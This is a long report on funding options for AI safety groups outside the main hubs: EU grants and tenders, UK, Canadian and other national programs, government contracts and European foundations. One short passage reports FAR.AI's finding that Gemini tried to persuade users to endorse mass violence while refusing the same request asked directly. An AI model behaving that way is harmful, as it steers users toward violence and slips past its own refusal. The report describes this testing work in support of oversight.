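| Starting | Researchers up to 10 years after their PhD | €1.5 million | 5 years |
| Consolidator | Researchers 5 to 15 years after their PhD | €2 million | 5 years |
| Advanced | Established research leaders | €2.5 million | 5 years |
| ERC Plus | Researchers with an outstanding record at any career stage | €7 million | 7 years |
| Synergy | Two to four researchers with their teams | €10 million | 6 years |

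Applicants for the first three types can request another €1 million if the project needs it, or €2 million if they are moving to Europe. The holder of a Starting Grant must spend at least half of their working time on the project and at least half of their working time in the EU or an associated country. A researcher in Cape Town would therefore usually have to move. The main exception is the Synergy Grant, which allows one member of the group to work at an institution outside these countries.

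Any public or private legal entity can host the grant, so the invented nonprofit could apply. It would normally have to employ the researcher, and a research organization also needs a formal gender equality plan. It would not need partners or money of its own. The grant covers all eligible direct costs and adds a flat 25% for indirect costs, except on subcontracted work. If the grant paid for all four of the nonprofit's staff, at a total of €240,000 a year, it would add €60,000, which would cover the rest of the group's spending, while Coefficient's 15% would not.

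ERC Starting Grants are hard to win. In the 2026 round, the ERC received 4,807 proposals and funded 421, or 8.8% (ERC, 2026). The success rate in the previous round was 12.2% (*Results of the ERC Starting Grant Call 2026*, a notice from EU-Büro, Germany's advice office for EU research funding). Applications had risen by 22.4% (ERC, *Starting Grants 2026 applications*, 2025), while the total awarded fell (Times Higher Education, *More US researchers secure ERC grants as success rate falls*, 2026).

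Institutions in Germany won 89 of the 421 grants. Britain, France, Switzerland and the Netherlands won another 154 between them, while Poland and the Czech Republic won six each. The ERC's figures do not include applications by country, so Poland's low total may reflect a lower success rate or fewer applicants.

The process is also slow. Applications for the 2027 Starting Grants closed on October 14, 2026. The ERC plans to announce the results by August 24, 2027, and to sign the grant agreements by December 22, more than 14 months after the deadline. The EU normally pays an advance on research grants soon after signing. In 14 months the invented nonprofit would spend €350,000, more than twice what it has in the bank.

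### What the ERC has funded

The European Research Council lets applicants choose their own topics. Its expert panels judge each proposal only on scientific excellence, and each panel's budget depends on how much money its applicants request, which keeps success rates similar across fields. An AI safety proposal therefore does not have to fit a set of research priorities, but it gains no advantage if a government considers the subject urgent.

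A few of the 2026 winners work on subjects close to AI safety. Only one title in the ERC's list of projects (ERC, 2026) mentions AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. In that project, ALIGNING-AI, Robert Gorwa of the WZB Berlin Social Science Center will study the politics and practice of alignment. Ryan Cotterell of ETH Zurich will study how transformers, the type of model behind most chatbots, compute and generalize. This is close to interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Michael Hahn of Saarland University will work on making language models' reasoning more reliable.

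None of the 421 titles mentions catastrophic or existential risk, which suggests that a researcher who wants an ERC grant does best with a question that also interests people outside AI safety. The titles are weak evidence of what researchers care about, since an applicant to a panel of computer scientists has good reason to describe safety work as basic computer science.

The WZB is a gGmbH, the German charitable company form, so that legal form is no obstacle to hosting a grant. Even a small Italian company, Andremacon, is a host in the 2026 round. But the WZB is a large institute with regular government funding, and its finances have little in common with those of a four-person nonprofit.

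### Horizon Europe consortium projects

The European Research Council is part of Horizon Europe, the EU's research program for 2021–2027, which also funds projects run jointly by several organizations. These consortium projects normally need at least three independent organizations, each from a different EU or associated country, with at least one in the EU. Many have ten or more. Organizations in some poorer countries, including South Africa and Kenya, can usually join and receive money, but they do not count toward the minimum of three.

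The indirect-cost rate is again 25%, and research projects generally receive all their eligible direct costs. About one in six proposals won funding in the program's first two years, though the odds vary greatly between calls. The European Commission aims to inform applicants within five months of the deadline and sign agreements within eight, which is faster than the ERC. Before applying, finding partners and agreeing on a plan can take months.

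Each partner's share of a project grant is much smaller than the total. If ten partners divided €4 million equally over four years, each would receive €100,000 a year, or €80,000 after indirect costs. That would pay for one researcher in Berlin and some travel. The coordinator has to collect reports and accounts from every partner, so a small nonprofit is usually better off joining a consortium than leading one.

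Unlike the ERC, the Commission chooses the subjects of most consortium projects. One example is ELSA (European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI), a network led by the German cybersecurity center CISPA. Much of its work concerns the security and robustness of AI systems, not catastrophic risk.

*From Frameworks to Factories* (Warso and Keseru, 2026), a study for the think tank Open Future, found that AI has no budget line of its own within Horizon Europe but appears across the program, most prominently in the part for digital technology, industry and space. The study also describes a shift in EU policy from ethics and rights toward competitiveness and computing infrastructure. In 2025 the Commission was aiming for up to €10 billion of investment in supercomputers and "AI Factories" for 2021–2027, including money from national governments and companies.

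The EU does not consistently label its AI spending, so it is hard to calculate how much goes to safety, and that shift does not prove that safety research is losing money. But a group that studies loss of control will probably find fewer suitable calls for proposals than one that wants to build European AI models. Some of the EU's most relevant safety funding comes from AI Office contracts rather than research grants.

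### National programs in Canada, Denmark and India

The Canadian AI Safety Institute, a government body, funds a research program specifically for AI safety. The program is run by CIFAR, a research organization that the federal and some provincial governments support. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) announced four new projects in February, which brought the program's total to sixteen. Each gets C$165,000 for one year, with a possible second year, as well as access to computing and expert support.

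All four are technical projects at the University of Alberta or the University of Toronto. At Alberta, Bei Jiang will try to estimate the probability of failures too rare to appear in ordinary tests, and Linglong Kong will study whether further training can reliably correct a model that misbehaves after release. At Toronto, Zhijing Jin will use game theory to look for safety guarantees when several AI systems work together, and Yonatan Kahn will use simulated physics data to study how models learn.

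Three of the four recipients already held Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, so most of this money went to people CIFAR knew. The program also covers much more than catastrophic risk, including research networks started in late 2025 on fake evidence in the courts and on linguistic inequality. Canadian researchers can get public AI safety funding for work on catastrophic risk or on these other topics, but both kinds of work compete for the same budget.

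Denmark's funding is less specialized, so a safety researcher at a Danish university would compete with everyone else who works on AI. According to fundsforNGOs' *Submit Applications for Research on Artificial Intelligence 2027 (Denmark)* (2026), the Independent Research Fund Denmark will give up to 5 million kroner (about €670,000), plus overhead, to collaborative AI projects. Applicants need a co-applicant and have until February 24, 2027, to apply.

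In 2025, India's government invited institutions to become partners of its new IndiaAI Safety Institute. *IndiaAI Safety Institute*, from andpurpose.world, lists academic and research institutions, startups, autonomous bodies and government agencies as eligible. A research nonprofit might qualify as a research institution, but a volunteer group such as AI Safety India does not clearly fit any category. The notice gave no amount and said that selected partners would learn the details later, so applicants could not tell from it how many researchers to plan for.

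### The Alignment Project

Unlike most national programs, the Alignment Project, run by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), offered public grants specifically for AI alignment to researchers almost anywhere. It launched on July 30, 2025, with £15 million. *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, compared this with the about $12 million that Open Philanthropy had spent on technical alignment and oversight projects the year before. Coefficient's own total for 2024 covers a much broader category. Transformer got most of its own funding from Open Philanthropy.

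By February 2026 the budget had grown to £27 million. About a fifth came from OpenAI, and the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* gave no breakdown of the rest. The backers fall into three groups:

- **Public bodies:** UK AISI, UK Research and Innovation, the British research agency ARIA, the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes, and CIFAR.
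- **Technology companies:** OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services.
- **Philanthropic funders and investors:** Schmidt Sciences, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Halcyon Futures, the Safe AI Fund, Sympatico Ventures and Renaissance Philanthropy.

Each funder could score applications by its own criteria and set its own terms. For example, the four Canadian projects are part of the Alignment Project but receive their money through CIFAR's program.

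UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* limited the first application to 500 words on the problem, 500 on the planned results and timetable, and 200 on the budget. Applications closed on September 10, and the institute planned to choose its shortlist within a week. Shortlisted applicants then had about four weeks to write a full proposal with help from an institute researcher, who took no part in the final decision. The institute planned to tell applicants its decisions by November 19.

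The applications came from 466 institutions. About one in eight applications reached the shortlist, and three in five of those were funded, so most unsuccessful applicants had to write only a short form. The overall success rate was slightly lower than the ERC's. If the funders spend the full £27 million on the 60 projects, the average grant will be £450,000, within the program's usual range of £50,000 to £1 million.

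Applications came from 42 countries, but the winners came from only eight. The UK government did not name the eight in its announcement, but they include Canada, Germany and the United States. Without the number of applications from each country, it is impossible to tell whether distance from the hubs made any difference, or whether most of the countries without winners sent only one or two proposals.

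The UK AI Security Institute chose three projects as examples, all in North America. LawZero, Bengio's nonprofit in Montreal, is developing a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, in language people can read. Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT are applying the economics of incentives and information to controlling AI. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict and steer.

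Bengio also sits on the program's advisory board. The institute said it would consider conflicts of interest from the first stage, but the award to LawZero is still a reason to want a clear public account of how the panel handled them.

In February UK AISI promised a second round for the summer of 2026, and its *Our priority research areas* repeated that plan. *The Alignment Project* now says that a similar program in 2026 is unlikely, although the institute expects to run further academic grant programs. A group that had saved money while waiting for the second round would have had to look elsewhere for funding. If the new programs are strictly academic, independent nonprofits may also become ineligible.

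The UK AI Security Institute says its Challenge Fund, one of its smaller programs, opened in March 2025 and offered grants of £50,000 to £200,000 to universities and nonprofits in Britain and abroad. The institute aimed to decide on each application within about ten weeks of receiving it.

| | ERC Starting Grant | Horizon Europe consortium | Alignment Project, first round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the recipient can be | EU or associated country | Mainly EU or associated countries | Anywhere, subject to checks |
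| Size | Up to €1.5 million over five years | Often several million euros, shared | £50,000 to £1 million |
| Indirect costs | Flat 25% | Flat 25% | Only those that directly support the project |
| Success rate | 8.8% in 2026 | Roughly one in six in the first two years | At most 7.5% |
| Deadline to agreement or decision | 14 months | Up to eight months, as a target | Ten weeks, as planned |

### Why independent nonprofits seldom win

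An independent nonprofit must first qualify as a host. UK AISI's *How to apply* invites applications from any country, from researchers at universities, startups and nonprofits and from "independent" teams. But UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) requires the lead applicant to have an employment contract with a registered host organization for the whole grant. A founder who has not yet registered a group cannot lead an application without finding a host, and neither can most PhD students.

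The institute also checks every applicant's finances and rejects applicants that look unstable. This protects public money and is rarely a problem for universities, but it is hard on a new group with enough money for only a few months, which may look unstable because it needs a grant.

Payment in arrears is another obstacle. The Alignment Project pays monthly, once the recipient has reported on its milestones, and makes advance payments only in exceptional cases. Suppose the invented nonprofit won a one-year grant of €300,000 and spent €25,000 a month. If the money for each month arrived a month later, the nonprofit would have spent €50,000 before receiving its first payment. With €150,000 in the bank, it could manage even if one report were late, but a group starting on a $25,000 regrant could not.

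LawZero, an independent nonprofit, won an award, but its large initial donations meant that it could wait for the money without cutting staff. The award shows that the rules do not exclude nonprofits, but it is little evidence of how likely a small group in Warsaw or Nairobi would be to win one.

The ERC and the Alignment Project both pay all eligible direct costs. Co-financing, a requirement to pay part of a project's cost from other sources, is more common in EU programs that help organizations adopt technology. Digital Europe, for example, often pays only half, so a nonprofit with a €300,000 project would have to find €150,000 elsewhere.

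Some groups do work that these grants will not pay for. The Alignment Project accepts policy research that fits its priorities, but it excludes lobbying and staff training. ERC grants fund original research projects led by a scientist. A campaign like PauseAI or an introductory course like AI Safety Collab could not plausibly apply to either for its main activity.

Researchers at nonprofits may also lack the track record that grant panels look for. An ERC panel considers up to ten research outputs and recognition from other scientists, and Starting Grant applicants should already have shown that they can work independently of their PhD supervisor. Someone who has spent three years publishing influential tests of AI models on a website may find it harder to meet these criteria than a postdoc who has more journal articles but fewer readers.

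An application for €1.5 million with average odds has an expected value of about €132,000, so a nonprofit can reasonably apply, but it cannot plan on winning. A weak proposal can also restrict the nonprofit from applying in later rounds.

### What universities gain and give up

For a university team, the greatest benefit of a public grant is its length. Five years is long enough to take on a PhD student and see the thesis finished, which a one-year philanthropic grant does not allow. The university pays salaries while it waits for reimbursement, and its finance office handles the reports. Its name also helps the team recruit, because a researcher who leaves still has a conventional academic job on their record.

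An ERC grant also gives the researcher some bargaining power with the university, because the holder can ask to move the grant, or part of it, to another eligible host. An Alignment Project grant agreement is with the university and ends if the lead researcher moves to another one.

The drawback of ERC grants is that they are slow. Work proposed in an October 2026 application for a Starting Grant is unlikely to begin before 2028. A plan to study a particular AI model would be out of date by then, so the proposal has to concern questions that will outlast current models. Grant holders can ask to reallocate their budget, but the panel will have chosen the project for its original scientific aims.

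Even a faster public program can leave a university too little time to hire. The Alignment Project expected work to start within two weeks of signing the agreement. One applicant objected that this left no time to recruit researchers, and that any delay would use up part of a short grant. The institute recommended four to six months for projects it paid for directly, and six to 24 months for the others. A university that needs three months to advertise and fill a post could lose half of a six-month project before its new researcher arrived.

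Programs differ in how much choice of subject they leave to a team. ERC applicants choose their own question, Horizon consortia work on questions set by the Commission, and the Alignment Project set priorities but accepted other work on alignment and control. The British and Canadian programs are the closest to what AI safety researchers already want to study, but they are newer and more exposed to a change of plan, as the missing second round shows.

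A team can reduce these problems by combining sources. The Alignment Project allows other funding if the applicant declares it, so a university group could hire its first researcher with a philanthropic grant and later use public money to keep the team together. Researchers in Tübingen have won funding from both Coefficient and the Alignment Project. An independent nonprofit could do the same, but it would have to pay its staff from its reserves until the public money arrived.

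## Government contracts and tenders

A government that wants AI models tested can hire a supplier to do it instead of funding research on testing. The government sets the task in the contract and can refuse to pay for work that falls short. With a research grant, the applicant usually designs the project, and an honest report of a failed experiment is a legitimate result.

A supplier has more freedom over price than a grantee. It can charge enough to cover all its rent and administration and keep any surplus. But if the price is fixed and the work takes longer than planned, the supplier bears the extra cost.

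Groups that have only ever had grants may also overlook value-added tax (VAT). A donor who gets nothing in return for a grant generally owes no VAT on it, but a contract is a sale, so VAT may be due. Find a Tender, the British government's procurement site, lists one AI contract at £9 million without VAT and £10.8 million with it. A British nonprofit that quoted a total price of £100,000 and then found it owed 20% VAT would keep only £83,333. The European Commission is generally exempt from VAT on what it buys.

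### The AI Office tender

In July 2025 the European Commission opened a tender called "Technical Assistance for AI Safety". The buyer is the Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose AI models. The act lets the office test these models and ask a developer to reduce a risk or restrict a model's availability.

The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), describes six lots. Five each cover one kind of risk and include largely the same services. The contractor holds workshops with the office to identify how harm could occur and how much risk is too much. It then builds new tests, adapts public ones and writes a standard procedure for reporting results. It also briefs the office regularly on new models and incidents. The office can order more demanding work, such as red-teaming, in which people try to make a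 model misbehave, or an uplift study, which measures how much a model helps people carry out a harmful task. Lot 6 covers software, cloud support and methods for testing AI agents.

The new tests are private to the Commission, which makes it harder for developers to train their models on the questions. It also means that a researcher at the contractor could spend a year on tests that never appear in a publication or a grant application.

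*Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* (SamuelK, 2025) lists the planned value of each lot. SamuelK works for Tendery.ai, which offered applicants free help. The contractor names in the table come from the winners' own announcements, and a dash means those announcements don't cover the lot.

| Lot | Planned value | Known contractors |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks | €1.8 million | FAR.AI (lead), SecureBio, SaferAI and three subcontractors |
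| 2. Cyberattacks | €2 million | – |
| 3. Loss of control | €1.8 million | – |
| 4. Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | FAR.AI, as a subcontractor |
| 5. Sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination | €1.2 million | Technopolis Group, with TNO, Algorithm Audit and others |
| 6. Software for testing agents | €1.08 million | – |

These values add up to €9.08 million, which matches the total in the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*, which covered the tender before it opened. *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a copy of the July notice on the Romanian tender site licitatia.ro, gives an estimate of €9.33 million. The winners did not announce the prices they agreed with the Commission, and these may differ from the planned values.

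FAR.AI, the Berkeley nonprofit, will lead the work on Lot 1 for three years. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) describes how the group divides the work. SecureBio assesses biological threats, and SaferAI covers risk modeling and governance. Among the subcontractors, GovAI helps model threats, Nemesys Insights supplies expertise on CBRN weapons, and Equistamp does the engineering for the tests.

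Lot 1's planned value comes to €600,000 a year. If the six organizations divided it equally, each would get €100,000, which would pay for fewer than two of the Berlin policy researchers or less than eight months of the San Francisco engineer. Even if the whole increase in the July estimate went to Lot 1, the average share would rise only to about €114,000.

Only one of the six organizations, SaferAI in Paris, appears to be based in the EU. FAR.AI and SecureBio are American, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp appear to be American, and GovAI is British. A European regulator is therefore paying a consortium led from one of the hubs, although SaferAI and SecureBio, which is in Cambridge, Massachusetts, are outside them.

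Lot 5 went to a more European team. Technopolis Group, a research consultancy, is working with the Dutch research organization TNO, the nonprofit Algorithm Audit, two other organizations, and academics at Leiden and Oxford. Their project runs from January 2026 to the end of 2028. Much of this lot has little to do with catastrophic AI risk.

The Commission's rules help explain how American groups could take part. The European Commission's *Design, Development and Deployment of Public-Facing Multilingual Chatbots* (2025) sets out the terms of another contract from the same directorate. Bidders could come from the EU or from any country in the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement, which includes the United States, Britain and Canada. Groups in India, Kenya and South Africa, which have not joined the agreement, could not lead a bid but could work as subcontractors. SamuelK reported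 the same exception for subcontractors in the AI safety tender.

### Whether the contracts cover their costs

The Digital Europe program funds the tender, according to *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (Werner, 2025). Unlike many of that program's grants, a contract does not formally require the supplier to find money elsewhere, though in practice donors have added some.

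Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) includes two grants to nonprofits for work on manipulation for the AI Office. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, directed $500,000 to FAR.AI for tests it is developing for the office's manipulation consortium. The consortium's contract is presumably Lot 4, where FAR.AI is a subcontractor responsible for red-teaming. Apart Research received $200,000 for a six-month task force that will give the office ways to measure manipulation.

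At $1.15 to the euro, the two grants are worth about €609,000, about half of Lot 4's planned three-year value. FAR.AI's grant alone is about €435,000, more than the €400,000 a year planned for the whole lot, which FAR.AI shares with at least one other organization.

Founders Pledge evidently thought that the contract money alone would not produce enough testing before August 2, 2026, when the office gained its enforcement powers. The contract price may be too low for the work, or the grants may pay for tests that the contract does not require. Timing could also explain the grants, since Founders Pledge wanted the tests ready before that date and said that the nonprofits needed money by then. It did not publish the contract budgets, so it is impossible to tell how much each reason matters.

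FAR.AI could attract this money partly because it had already done similar work. In an earlier test, it found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, even though the model refused when asked for the same thing directly. After FAR.AI reported the problem, Google built its own tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. A new European group bidding at the same price would need its own donor or a cheaper way to do the work.

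Founders Pledge made three other AI grants in the same period, bringing the total to about $1.16 million. The largest, $301,600, went to Future Matters, a Berlin nonprofit that runs groups in which about 130 organizations share information and coordinate their plans. The EvalEval Coalition, which has created a common format for test results, got $63,000 for a public dashboard. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, got $100,000 for polling and communications to defend Britain's AI safety institutions. A government might conceivably buy the dashboard, but it is unlikely to put the coordination groups or the polling and communications out to tender.

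### British contracts without competition

Mila, the Montreal institute, won a contract larger than the average share of Lot 1 without competing for it. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) directly awarded Mila £720,000 for work on the International AI Safety Report, an expert review that Yoshua Bengio chairs (DSIT, *International Resource*, 2025). The contract was due to run from June 3, 2025, to the end of March 2026, so it was worth about £72,000 a month.

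Much of the £720,000 was for paying other people to work on the report, so it would be misleading to count it all as income that Mila could use for its own research. In its April notice, DSIT (2025) said that the UK AI Security Institute, the report's secretariat, needed an organization to find, employ and pay the technical specialists who would write it. The supplier also had to provide people such as designers and proofreaders.

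According to the notice, Mila and Bengio had delivered two earlier reports. The contract was due to start only six weeks after the notice. DSIT lists the same value with and without VAT, which suggests that Mila did not have to add British VAT to its price.

SaferAI also got a British contract this way, for £63,542.92 in October 2025. It was the only bidder, and DSIT gave technical reasons for the lack of competition. Direct awards save a small group the cost of bidding against others, but the buyer has to know the group first.

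### Bidding and waiting for payment

The AI Office tender was open for a little over six weeks, from July 10 to August 25, 2025. SamuelK advised organizations with fewer than 15 people to find a partner, and those with more than 50 people and three years of history to apply alone. Organizations in between might manage without a partner. Every bidder would need at least one substantial past project. By this standard, most technical safety organizations are too small to bid alone and would have to join a larger group's bid.

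A small group also has to choose its partners carefully. Under the rules of the Commission's chatbot tender, an organization that joined two competing bids as a full partner would get both rejected. It could be a subcontractor on several bids, but then the lead bidders would decide how much work it got.

Suppose the invented euro-area nonprofit has two people work on a bid for a month, at about €5,000 each. The bid costs €10,000, so if one bid in five succeeds, the group spends €50,000 on bidding for every contract it wins. That is a sixth of the €300,000 it would earn from an average share of Lot 1 over three years. Raising its price to recover this cost could lose it the contract. In Find Tender's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*, price accounts for 20% of the score and social value for 10%.

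SamuelK argued that EU contracts for AI work usually go to the same consultants because those consultants know the paperwork and AI safety groups do not apply. Tendery.ai earns money by helping bidders, so it benefits when more organizations bid. FAR.AI's win in Lot 1 shows that specialists can win when they apply, though FAR.AI is a fairly large and well-funded one. Technopolis is closer to the experienced consultants SamuelK described, since it had already worked for the AI Office on the code of practice for general-purpose models.

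Winning a tender does not bring in money immediately. Technopolis started work in January, about five months after the deadline for bids. The hypothetical nonprofit would have spent €125,000 of its €150,000 by then if it had no other income.

The first payment can come months after work starts. The Commission's chatbot contract links payments to reports due in months 5, 12 and 18. The Commission then has 30 days to approve or reject each report. If it rejects one, the supplier has 15 days to fix it, and the Commission has another 30 days to review the new version. A nonprofit whose whole staff worked on a contract like this would have a serious cash-flow problem if it received no advance.

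| Stage | Time since the start | Money spent |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier submits the first report | 5 months | €125,000 |
| Commission approves it at the first attempt | 6 months | €150,000 |
| Commission approves it after one rejection | 7½ months | €187,500 |

Even if the Commission approved the first report, the group would run out of money before the approval came and would still have to wait for the transfer. The AI safety contracts may have easier terms, and a subcontractor may be able to negotiate monthly payments from the lead organization. The lead organization would then need enough cash to pay its subcontractors before the Commission paid it.

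### Depending on one buyer

A three-year contract is longer than most philanthropic grants, but few customers buy tests of catastrophic AI risk. An average share of Lot 1 would be a third of the invented nonprofit's budget. If the group lost that income when the contract ended, it would have to cut one or two of its four jobs.

The AI Office may need outside contractors less as it hires more staff. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) estimates that the office will have about 40 openings for contract staff in 2027, if the budget allows. New staff could take over some of the testing, and the office might recruit them from its suppliers. However, a bigger office could order more outside work, because it would have more people to supervise the work and use the results.

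Any follow-up to contracts that end in 2028 would need money from the EU's next long-term budget, which covers 2028 to 2034. The Commission can sometimes extend a successful contract without a new competition. In its chatbot tender, it reserved the right to buy similar services worth up to half the original contract within three years. The same clause in Lot 1 would allow another €900,000 of work at the planned price.

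SecureBio has reduced its dependence on the Commission by selling similar work to more than one government. SecureBio (2026) describes the EU contract as its second major one for biological evaluations, after an award from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It will also supply tests it has already developed, including one that measures a model's knowledge of virology. A group that has paid to develop a test can sell it again at lower cost, unless the first buyer insisted on keeping it private.

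Founders Pledge argues that the American, British and EU testing bodies need outside experts even for their basic work. National regulators in Europe need expertise too, but may not be able to afford it. According to the Future of Life Institute, Kai Zenner, a digital policy adviser at the European Parliament, warned in 2025 that "most member states are almost broke" and were losing technical staff to better-paying technology companies.

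### Working for a regulator while trying to influence it

A contractor that helps the AI Office enforce the law may also want to change the law or criticize how the office applies it. The Commission's chatbot tender includes a declaration that bidders have no professional conflicting interest, meaning other work that would prevent them from doing the job impartially, such as advising the AI developers they would be testing. The rule does not ban policy work in general, so a contractor could probably still comment on draft legislation at its own expense, provided it did not use confidential information from the contract.

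Contractors' own caution may be a bigger problem than the formal rules. The AI Office approves its contractors' reports, can order extra work from them and will probably write the next tender. A group that relies on the office for a third of its income has a reason to soften its criticism, even if nobody asks it to. This would be hard to detect because organizations rarely disclose criticism they have withheld.

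Support for the regulator can also look self-interested. If SaferAI called for more testing under the AI Act, a company opposed to the idea could point out that SaferAI sells testing to the AI Office. SaferAI might still be right, but a group with no contract would be in a better position to make the argument. Technopolis Group, which helped the office prepare the code of practice, might hesitate to point out faults in it.

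If contractors did become quieter, AI companies would face less opposition in Brussels. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, summarized an investigation by two lobbying watchdogs, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. The watchdogs found that US companies made up nearly half of the organizations invited to special workshops for model providers on the code of practice. Model providers unsurprisingly dominated workshops meant for them, but the watchdogs also found that some 350 civil society, academic and European business organizations had more limited access to the process.

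However, contractors learn things that outside critics cannot. They see which tests the office can use and where its staff lack expertise, and they can raise problems privately in their regular briefings. The public cannot check whether the office acts on that advice, and confidentiality may prevent a contractor from repeating it elsewhere. FAR.AI was free to report its Gemini findings directly to Google, but it might need permission to do the same with results from the Commission's private tests.

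A large organization can do both kinds of work more easily by paying its policy staff from donations and keeping them off the contract. The invented nonprofit has only four people, so the same person might test models for the AI Office and write about how the office should regulate them. The nonprofit could limit the conflict by taking a small subcontract for a narrow technical task, but it would still need grants for most of its budget.

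## European foundations and local donors

Some of Europe's large foundations have pooled money for work on AI since 2020 through the European AI & Society Fund. The fund's *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI* reports that it raised €10 million in 18 months. Since 2020, the fund has awarded €13.6 million to organizations in 27 countries.

The fund has awarded about $15.6 million in total (at $1.15 to the euro), less than 4% of what Coefficient gave to AI safety in 2025 alone. It also supports a different kind of work.

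### What the European AI & Society Fund supports

A recent round of renewals illustrates the fund's priorities. Of the 24 grantees that submitted proposals, 14 won another two years of support, according to the European AI & Society Fund's *€1.8 million to sustain 14 public interest organisations redirecting AI*. The table sorts 13 of these grants, worth €1.75 million in total, by main purpose.

| Main purpose | Recipients | Amount | Share |
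|---|---|---|---|
| Rights of disabled people, racial minorities and sex workers | European Disability Forum, European Network Against Racism, European Sex Workers' Rights Alliance | €440,000 | 25% |
| Shaping and enforcing EU AI law | CDT Europe, EDRi, ICCL Enforce | €440,000 | 25% |
| Power of large technology companies | Foxglove, GFF, The Good Lobby Italy | €376,709 | 22% |
| AI in government and policing | Algorithm Audit, Civio, Homo Digitalis | €374,900 | 21% |
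| Consumer protection in technical standards | ANEC | €118,800 | 7% |
| Catastrophic AI risk | None | €0 | 0% |

Several grants fit more than one row. Foxglove, which takes technology companies and governments to court, also supports more than 900 Amazon workers in a case about union-busting. The Good Lobby wants AI to be an issue in Italy's 2027 elections. Sorting the grants differently would not change the last row, because none of the 13 project descriptions mentions catastrophic risk or loss of control.

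Some of this work could still help AI safety. ICCL Enforce, part of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, received the largest grant, €200,000, partly to work with the authorities that will enforce the AI Act in Ireland. Algorithm Audit, which also has a share of Lot 5 of the AI Office's tender, is designing tests for government chatbots that answer citizens' questions. Officials who learn to investigate a biased welfare system may be better prepared to investigate more dangerous AI systems. But the overlap is limited because the AI Office in Brussels enforces the rules for the most capable models.

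The European AI & Society Fund gave €2 million to 15 projects on accountability, which cover workers' rights, the effects of data centers, and the profiling of Black and migrant communities. It also paid eight teams of fellows to study market power in the AI industry. Its *Strategy 2026-2030* names climate, labor and the "social fabric" as areas for more targeted grants.

An AI safety group could apply to one of the fund's open calls, but it would probably need a project on one of these subjects. It would also face a lot of competition. The European AI & Society Fund's *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026* (2026) reports a record 325 proposals in 2025, when the fund distributed €2.4 million in new money. At about €135,000 each, the average for the 13 renewals, that would have paid for about 18 grants.

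The average renewal is worth about €67,000 a year over two years, a little more than the cost of one of the Berlin policy researchers. Eight of the 14 recipients can use their grants as core funding. Algorithm Audit said an earlier grant allowed it to hire more full-time staff.

### American money in a European fund

Seven of the 18 partners listed by the European AI & Society Fund are American: the Ford, MacArthur, Hewlett, Mott and Mozilla foundations, the Open Society Foundations, and AI Collaborative. Luminate is based in London, but its money comes from eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, whose group of organizations also includes AI Collaborative. The announcement of the €10 million did not list each partner's contribution, so the American share could be well above or below seven eighteenths.

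In early 2023 the fund's grantees depended heavily on three of its partners (the Open Society Foundations, the Robert Bosch Foundation and Luminate), especially for core funding. Some grantees worried because several of their main funders were reviewing their strategies. Like AI safety groups, European rights groups therefore depend on a few large donors whose decisions they cannot influence. At least two of those three partners rely on fortunes made largely in the United States.

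### Why established foundations hold back

The European AI & Society Fund's *Who's funding AI & Society work in Europe?* (2023) draws on a survey of the fund's grantees and commissioned interviews with 11 European foundations that had not joined the fund, including the Erste Foundation, the Kühne Foundation and the Sigrid Rausing Trust. It also draws on an interview with a program manager at the MacArthur Foundation and public information about 32 other organizations.

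The interviews were about AI's effects on society in general, so they are only indirect evidence of what foundations think about catastrophic risk. But a foundation that considers disinformation too far from its mission is unlikely to start funding AI work with projects on loss of control.

Few of the foundations named AI in their programs. Most described their main subject as democracy, a focus the fund attributes partly to Europe's experience of Nazism and the Second World War. A program officer can argue that AI fits a program on democracy because it now affects elections, journalism and minority rights. That argument is harder to make for research into whether a model behaves differently during testing.

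Foundations may not fund AI work even when it is closely connected to their existing programs. One program manager who worked with young immigrants saw that AI was spreading disinformation and extremism among them. The manager proposed extending the program to cover this, but did not expect to persuade the foundation's leaders, who took a narrower view of its purpose and did not want to "dilute" its work.

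Lack of expertise was another common reason. At one foundation, a trustee became interested in AI and directed money to two conferences. The fund expected the foundation's involvement to end there because the staff had no background in the subject and considered it "too complicated". Another foundation's program manager also lacked that background but was willing to hire outside experts. The fund concluded that a foundation usually enters the field because one trustee or manager pushes for it.

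Foundations also had other urgent demands on their money in 2023, including the war in Ukraine, climate change and high inflation. Many were cautious by habit or had legal limits on how quickly they could change course. Fondation de France, an umbrella for more than 900 foundations, was an exception, having made digital change one of three priorities in its five-year strategy. Even so, it was struggling to find qualified staff at the time. It has since joined the fund.

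The interviews offer less evidence that foundations had considered catastrophic risk and rejected it. The best evidence of skepticism comes from the fund itself. Catherine Miller, who directed the fund at the time and now leads it jointly with Evelyne Paradis, advised caution in *Turning the tide on AI* (Miller, 2025) about "prophesies" such as OpenAI's claim that it knew how to build artificial general intelligence.

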